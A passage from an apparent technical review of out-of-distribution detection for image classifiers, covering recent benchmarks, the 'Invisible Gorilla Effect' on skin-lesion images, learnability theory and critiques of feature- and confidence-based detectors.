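*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also varied the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained VGG-13, an older convolutional design, from scratch in three ways and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet.

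They sorted the unfamiliar sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the familiar images in CLIP's feature space, using four distance measures and a clustering algorithm. This avoids the circularity in OpenOOD's ImageNet groups, where a set counts as "near" if earlier detectors did badly on it. However, images that are close in CLIP's feature space need not be the ones that confuse a particular classifier. The test sets also include resized LSUN images, which OpenOOD had dropped as too easy.

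Small differences in an average can arise by chance, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked 22 scores within each combination of data and training. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would produce. Where they did, Conover's test compared the scores in pairs to find the group that was not significantly different from the top-ranked one. The table lists the scores that appeared most often in these groups.

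| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own errors | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | Energy, max logit, NNGuide | No clear leader |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM compares the direction of an image's features with the average direction for each class, and NNGuide combines the energy score with the similarity to nearby training images. The residual and reconstruction scores, like part of ViM, measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the patterns of variation in the training data. The OOD rows compare unfamiliar images only with correctly classified familiar ones, so there is no penalty for confusing misclassified familiar images with new objects. This favours logit-based scores more than the usual AUROC does.

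Neural collapse is the proposed reason for the difference between the columns. Late in training, a classifier's features can cluster tightly around the mean of each class, with the means aligned with the weights of the last layer. On one measure of this alignment, where 0 is perfect, VGG-13 scored between 0.03 and 0.13 and the transformer between 0.85 and 1.27. The direction to the nearest cluster is informative when the clusters are tight, but otherwise it is more useful to check whether the features follow the overall pattern of the training data. The transformer was also pretrained and VGG-13 was not, so the contrast can't be attributed to architecture alone.

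If the shape of the features determines which detector works, a developer could measure that shape and choose a detector without any unfamiliar images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple predictor on the VGG-13 results and used it to shortlist detectors for each ResNet-18 model. They then measured the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best score among all 22 detectors. Compared with always using CTM, the best fixed choice, the shortlists reduced this gap by 55% on near-OOD images, 75% on mid-OOD and 80% on far-OOD.

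Those percentages overstate how well the predictor works. The shortlists contained about eight of the 22 scores, and the evaluation judges each list by its best member, which a developer without unfamiliar images couldn't identify. The predictor's lists still had a smaller shortfall than random lists of the same size, at 0.93 versus 1.46 on near-OOD images and 0.50 versus 1.43 on far-OOD ones. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, random lists did about as well as the predictor. Choosing a detector from the features alone has therefore worked only between closely related convolutional networks so far.

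### Medical, plankton and industrial images

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) applies the OpenOOD approach to medicine, with benchmarks built on microscope images of tissue, video of keyhole surgery and brain scans. It compares 24 post-hoc detectors and concludes that rankings from everyday photographs don't transfer to medical images. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, work on medical images has found that feature-based scores can beat probability-based ones, depending on how varied the data are and how the classes are structured.

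A 2025 benchmark on plankton images also suggests that rankings depend on the kind of image. ViM, which uses features as well as logits, outperformed 21 other detectors, most clearly on far-OOD images. On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, it had trailed ASH on both near- and far-OOD images. ICONIC-444 contains over three million images in 444 classes, all taken by the same industrial sorting machine, so it allows similar comparisons on new objects without a change of camera.

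Out-of-distribution detection may be harder for classifiers trained on a single kind of image. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that such a classifier keeps the few directions in feature space that separate its classes and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain. For example, a network trained only on chest X-rays gains nothing in training from representing what distinguishes X-rays from other images. Scores based on distances or logits would then miss the change.

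### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found cases where an unfamiliar input is easier to detect the more it resembles the training data, the opposite of what researchers usually expect. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without pen marks or colour charts, then tested whether detectors flagged photographs that contained them. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the reddish lesions, than for black ink.

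The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white often overlooked someone in a black gorilla suit. The study covers 40 detectors, 3,795 settings and seven benchmarks. Anthony and colleagues annotated 11,355 images by the colour of the artefact, and called a colour "similar" if its red, green and blue values were close enough to those of the average lesion. The table gives AUROCs for two networks, first for similar colours and then for dissimilar ones.

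| Detector | Ink, VGG16 | Ink, transformer | Charts, VGG16 | Charts, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.601, 0.598 | 0.692, 0.691 | 0.455, 0.450 | 0.587, 0.586 |
| ASH | 0.650, 0.659 | 0.695, 0.702 | 0.419, 0.419 | 0.617, 0.617 |
| KNN | 0.837, 0.621 | 0.822, 0.703 | 0.813, 0.742 | 0.915, 0.910 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.800, 0.524 | 0.795, 0.694 | 0.744, 0.741 | 0.915, 0.912 |

ASH leads on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 but is far behind the distance-based scores on images with charts. The classifier's confidence would not be expected to fall much on these images, because the lesion is still visible. Ink colour can also reverse a ranking. On VGG16, Mahalanobis beats MSP by 0.20 for red ink but loses to it by 0.07 for the other colours.

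On the skin benchmarks with a ResNet-18, feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 percentage points when colours went from similar to dissimilar, while confidence-based ones lost 1.5. Of the 40 detectors, only the diffusion method of Graham and colleagues with plain pixel error showed no drop on any of these benchmarks. Plain pixel error had failed on CIFAR-10 against images of house numbers.

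Ink and charts don't change the correct diagnosis, so they are a form of covariate shift, which many users would want a detector to ignore. But the lesion classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on images with black ink, so the marks that detectors tend to miss do cause errors.

#### Controls

Photographs with red charts might differ from those with black ones in other ways, such as the clinic that took them. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts and left everything else unchanged. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion. They shifted all the pixels in a chart by the same amount to keep its texture. For most detectors, the charts in lesion colour were again easier to detect.

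In another control, Anthony and colleagues changed the target instead of the artefact. Hearts appear bright in chest X-rays, and with a classifier trained to recognise enlarged hearts, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell by 6.3% on average from the brightest square to the darkest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares were easier to detect, and the AUROC fell by 4.3% from the darkest square to the brightest. The squares were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the classifiers had learned to look at. I find this the most convincing part of the study.

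The headline figure for ink is less secure. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists only 22 images with red ink alone, against 839 with black, and the recolouring covered charts but not ink. Anthony and colleagues also chose the best setting, including the feature layer, separately for each kind of artefact. The best result from dozens of layers on 22 images can easily be too high. At some layers, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no better than black or purple. On the charts, which have far more images, the table shows hardly any difference for Mahalanobis.

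The industrial tests are smaller still. The metal nut test had eight images of each ink colour, and the two inks were almost equally far from the colour of the nuts.

#### A proposed explanation

Anthony and colleagues suggest that differences in artefact colour fall along directions in which the features of ordinary training images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences along those directions, so a black mark can get a lower anomaly score than a red one even when it changes the features more.

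To test this, they measured how well each direction separated similar from dissimilar artefacts and compared that with the direction's variance on the training images. The rank correlation was 0.47, which supports the idea but leaves much unexplained. KNN doesn't divide by the variance, yet its gap for ink is about as large as the Mahalanobis distance's.

The explanation suggests removing the five directions that respond most to artefact colour before computing the distance. Anthony and colleagues found these directions with the charts and applied the correction to ink, where it narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors but not all. The correction needs examples of artefacts in different colours, which a developer may not have. Varying the colours at random during training needs no such examples, but it helped some detectors and widened the gap for others. Strong colour variation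 also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

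## Whether a model trained only on familiar classes can detect unfamiliar ones, 2022–2026

The lesion classifier in the previous section did not need to learn about black ink, and detectors that relied on its features often missed it. Every detector trained without outliers has a version of this problem, because its training data contain nothing unfamiliar. Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when familiar data alone can be enough in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper.

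### When detection is learnable

In their setting, an algorithm receives n labelled familiar examples and picks a classifier h from a fixed family, such as all networks of a given size. Besides the K known labels, h can answer "unfamiliar". If a share α of later inputs is unfamiliar, the error of h is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

where R_in and R_out are its average losses on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's error approaches that of the best classifier in the family as n grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every α and every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration, although the algorithm sees only the familiar data.

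If any pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data is possible, detection is not learnable for any family of models that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting inputs. This is because the two kinds of data can overlap. Suppose half of the familiar images are of type A and half are of type B, and all the unfamiliar images are of type B. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting type B gives an error of 10% and rejecting it gives 45%. If 90% are unfamiliar, accepting type B gives 90% and rejecting it gives 5%. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

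AUROC doesn't depend on α, but it has a similar problem. Ranking type B as more suspicious than type A gives an AUROC of 0.75 if the unfamiliar images are type B and 0.25 if they are type A.

Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the family of classifiers can reject any given input, has no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept, and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is an obstacle here, although it normally makes supervised learning possible. This is roughly because unfamiliar data could lie anywhere outside the familiar data, so the classifier would have to accept exactly the familiar region, and such a family can't match every shape that region could take.

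These are worst-case results about one algorithm facing many possible pairings, so they don't show that a particular detector must fail on a particular data set. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some more restricted settings:

- Familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the network is large enough. This result covers the maximum softmax probability (MSP), ODIN's temperature scaling and the energy score.
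- Only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, and for each of them a single classifier comes close to the best result on the familiar data and on all the possible unfamiliar data at once.
- Familiar and unfamiliar data together cover the input space fairly evenly, and some classifier in a family of limited complexity makes no errors. Regions without training examples must then be unfamiliar.

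Digital photographs meet the finiteness requirement, but there are about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-sized images, so meeting it is of little practical help with a real training set. The condition about a single good classifier is close to what a developer would want to find out.

The most practical result is that the nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible error on far-OOD data as the training set grows, provided that the known classes are learnable and a fixed distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs in a bounded space. Near-OOD data may overlap with the familiar data, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible there. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

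Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one training-set size must suffice for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the size may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. This helps explain why detectors can work in practice, but a developer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell how much data is enough.

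### Missing familiar features

Learning theory doesn't show what real networks respond to. In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which says that max logit works mainly because new objects lack familiar features, so the network doesn't need to detect unfamiliar ones. For example, a classifier of dogs and birds may have features for fur, snouts and wings. A bicycle activates few of these, so all the logits stay low, even if the network has no feature for spokes.

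Some of the evidence comes from counting active features. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes produced about ten features with a value above 1, while images of the other four produced about six.

Dietterich and Guyer then tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or to the background. They trained a network on eight object classes and treated seven others as new. To find which features depended on the object, they blurred the object in images of the known classes and left the background unchanged. For the new image with the lowest max logit, features that normally respond to the object and support the class accounted for 6.2 units of the shortfall in the logit, and the other object-related features accounted for 1.3. Across 857 new images, the first group explained nearly all the variation in the score.

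This accounting could miss a feature that reacts only to new objects, because blurring a known object would not affect it. The hypothesis's predictions are a better test. If detection depends on missing features, hiding a known object should make it look new, and blurring the known objects did lower the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540. Learning more features should also improve detection. When a network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes also learned 80 more, its AUROC on ten new classes rose from 0.757 to 0.886.

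Another prediction was that max logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight to features irrelevant to the predicted class. Max logit did better in all five tests, but these used only convolutional networks. The Mahalanobis distance has since done very well on fine-tuned transformers, so the hypothesis explains logit-based scores better than it explains detection in general.

If the hypothesis is right, max logit will miss a new object that appears next to a familiar one, because the familiar object supplies the expected features. Scoring each pixel or object separately reduces this problem. New objects that share most of their features with a known class are harder to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confidently mistake very similar new classes for known ones.

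### Do detectors measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues reject the practice of using a classifier trained on familiar classes to detect unfamiliar ones. They argue that a distance-based score measures whether an image's features are unusual, and a confidence-based score measures whether the network is unsure which known label to assign, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. They presented this argument in a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 and later published an extended version.

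In one of their examples, a ResNet-18 learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. With dogs as the unfamiliar class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The task didn't require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, and the features of the two almost entirely overlapped. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

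A network can distinguish three classes using very few features, so these examples are extreme. Li and colleagues therefore also examined two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They split the Mahalanobis detector's error, 1 − AUROC, into parts as follows.

1. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar features, using examples of both, and tested it on held-out images. They attribute its remaining error to indistinguishable features.
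2. They found the main directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar features vary. They then kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. They attribute the improvement to the removal of irrelevant features.
3. They counted any remaining gap between the improved detector and the linear classifier as other error.

Suppose the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.80, or 0.90 with the best directions, and the linear classifier reaches 0.94. The Mahalanobis distance then falls 0.20 short of a perfect AUROC, with 0.06 due to indistinguishable features (1 − 0.94), 0.10 to irrelevant features (0.90 − 0.80) and 0.04 to other causes (0.94 − 0.90).

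In the tests, choosing the best directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, this nearly closed the gap to the linear classifier. But the choice requires unfamiliar images, and it doesn't carry over from one set of these images to another. For the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD, the set of new classes from ImageNet-21K, made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant variation using only familiar images, but on the transformers they improved little on the plain distance or did worse.

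A classifier can also have low confidence in images of familiar classes. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so more than one label is correct. The networks were less confident about these photographs, and confidence separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

A network can also make the opposite error and be confident about something unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that confidence on the "striped" images from Textures was indistinguishable from confidence on familiar images. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues had found a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, among the striped images, so some of that confidence may have been justified.

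Larger networks reduced the error, but slowly. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, MSP wrongly accepted 77.4% of the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 transformer, which was trained on 142 million images. Even with this transformer's features, the linear classifier's error was over 5%. For all twelve networks compared, the best of six detectors did worse than the linear classifier.

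### Tests of the usual remedies

Combining distance and confidence should help if they fail on different images. Li and colleagues added the two scores after putting them on the same scale. The sum improved detection on Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. An image with the same features as a familiar one also has the same logits, so no combination of the two scores can detect it.

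Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure made a CIFAR-10 classifier less accurate on known classes whose appearance had changed. They trained a ResNet-18 with outliers from TIN-597, a set of photographs from 597 ImageNet classes, and tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on known classes from two other photograph collections. Its accuracy on these images was over 10% lower than with ordinary training. Teaching a network to be unsure about many kinds of image can evidently also make it unsure about familiar objects that look different.

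The size of this loss may depend on how Li and colleagues applied the method. They used outliers throughout 100 passes over the training data, with two outliers for every familiar image, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had usually added outliers only for the last ten passes. Li and colleagues also found lower accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found no such drop with Outlier Exposure.

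Ensembles and other Bayesian methods rely on disagreement between networks to detect unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited familiar data, only one set of parameters remains plausible, so the disagreement disappears even though unfamiliar objects still exist. To illustrate this, they trained a linear layer to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using the features of a trained ResNet-18, and approximated the range of plausible weights with a Gaussian distribution. As they added training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse, until it roughly matched detection with a single set of weights.

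This experiment does not test an ensemble, because the features were fixed and enough data will determine the weights of a single linear layer. Whole networks can give the same predictions on every familiar image and still differ on other images, where the familiar data don't determine their behaviour. More data therefore may not remove the disagreement in an ensemble, though its members won't necessarily disagree about a given unfamiliar object.

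### Better density models and worse detection

Density models are not trained on the classifier's narrow task, but Li and colleagues object that a model of familiar data provides only one of the two likelihoods in the ratio described earlier.

In an example where each data point is a single number, familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ. Setting μ = 0 describes the familiar data perfectly, but lowering μ below 0 improves detection.

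| Mean of the model, μ | Fit to the familiar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect | 0.855 |
| −1 | Worse | 0.919 |
| Far below 0 | Extremely bad | 0.921 |

A model centred at μ = 0 ranks 2 and −2 as equally unusual. If its centre is far to the left, it ranks larger numbers as less familiar, which is the best ranking when the unfamiliar numbers lie to the right.

The example works only because we know where the unfamiliar data are. If their mean were −2, the accurate model would still have an AUROC of 0.855, but the AUROC of the model centred far to the left would fall to 0.079. So a good fit doesn't guarantee the best detection, but the example gives no reason to prefer a bad fit when the unfamiliar data could lie on either side.

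Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real features. For a ResNet-50, they gradually replaced the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike. The Gaussian model fitted the familiar features progressively worse, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. With normalizing flows trained on CelebA faces, better likelihood at first improved the detection of CIFAR-10 images but eventually made it worse.

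One reason may be that a density model describes details that don't matter for the task. Suppose half of the training images show 1,000 breeds of dog and the other half show 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is will give a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat's. These probabilities are accurate but don't help detect other animals. Li and colleagues suggest modelling only the properties that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but acknowledge that these may be hard to specify.

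### How far the argument reaches

Li and colleagues call the error of their linear classifier irreducible, meaning that no feature-based detector could avoid it. But a nonlinear score can detect inputs that a linear classifier can't. Suppose a feature is near −1 for one known class, near +1 for the other, and near 0 for unfamiliar images. Any linear score gets an AUROC of 0.5, while the distance to the nearest class mean separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly. The Mahalanobis score is nonlinear in the same way.

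Real features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes linear classifiers much more powerful than in this example. The true limit may therefore be close to the estimate, but the figure of over 5% for DINOv2 is not a proven minimum. It also applies only to the last features before the logits, and earlier layers may retain information that these features have lost.

Others have since used similar classifiers to test whether poor detection is due to the features or the detector. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, uses linear classifiers and small nonlinear networks. On three of its five tasks, these classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.5 even after training on unfamiliar examples, so the features seem to contain no usable signal. On the other two, the AUROC reached 0.60, about 0.08 above the average detector but less than 0.05 above the best one.

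Balachandran, an independent researcher, responds to Li and colleagues in the 2026 preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable*. Balachandran agrees that detectors fall short of a classifier trained on unfamiliar examples, but adds that a faulty benchmark can exaggerate the failure. In a test on scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326 because the training data included memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

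In the corrected tests, the detectors still did worse than a linear classifier trained with unfamiliar examples. On four held-out document classes, the best detector had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the linear classifier. On newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the linear classifier 0.88. So the network often contained a useful signal, but the detectors picked up most of it in some cases and almost none in others. This supports Li and colleagues' claim about irrelevant features, but not the view that detection generally fails. As with their linear classifier, a nonlinear score could do better than this one.

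Li and colleagues also have to explain why some detectors, such as the pretrained transformer of Fort and colleagues, do well on near-OOD images. They reply that pretraining on many classes gives a network more features that happen to separate unfamiliar images. They also saw a jump in performance on ImageNet-OOD among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-OOD images. Both explanations are plausible, but the first is also a reason to keep using such detectors. A score that usually rises with unfamiliarity can be useful even if it doesn't measure unfamiliarity itself, as long as developers test it on the kinds of object they expect to matter.

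The argument matters less to users who only want to catch wrong labels, a task for which Krumpl and colleagues had found MSP well suited. But the overlap between dogs and trucks still affects these users, because a dog that the network confidently labels "truck" is a classification error as well as an unfamiliar object, and MSP misses it.
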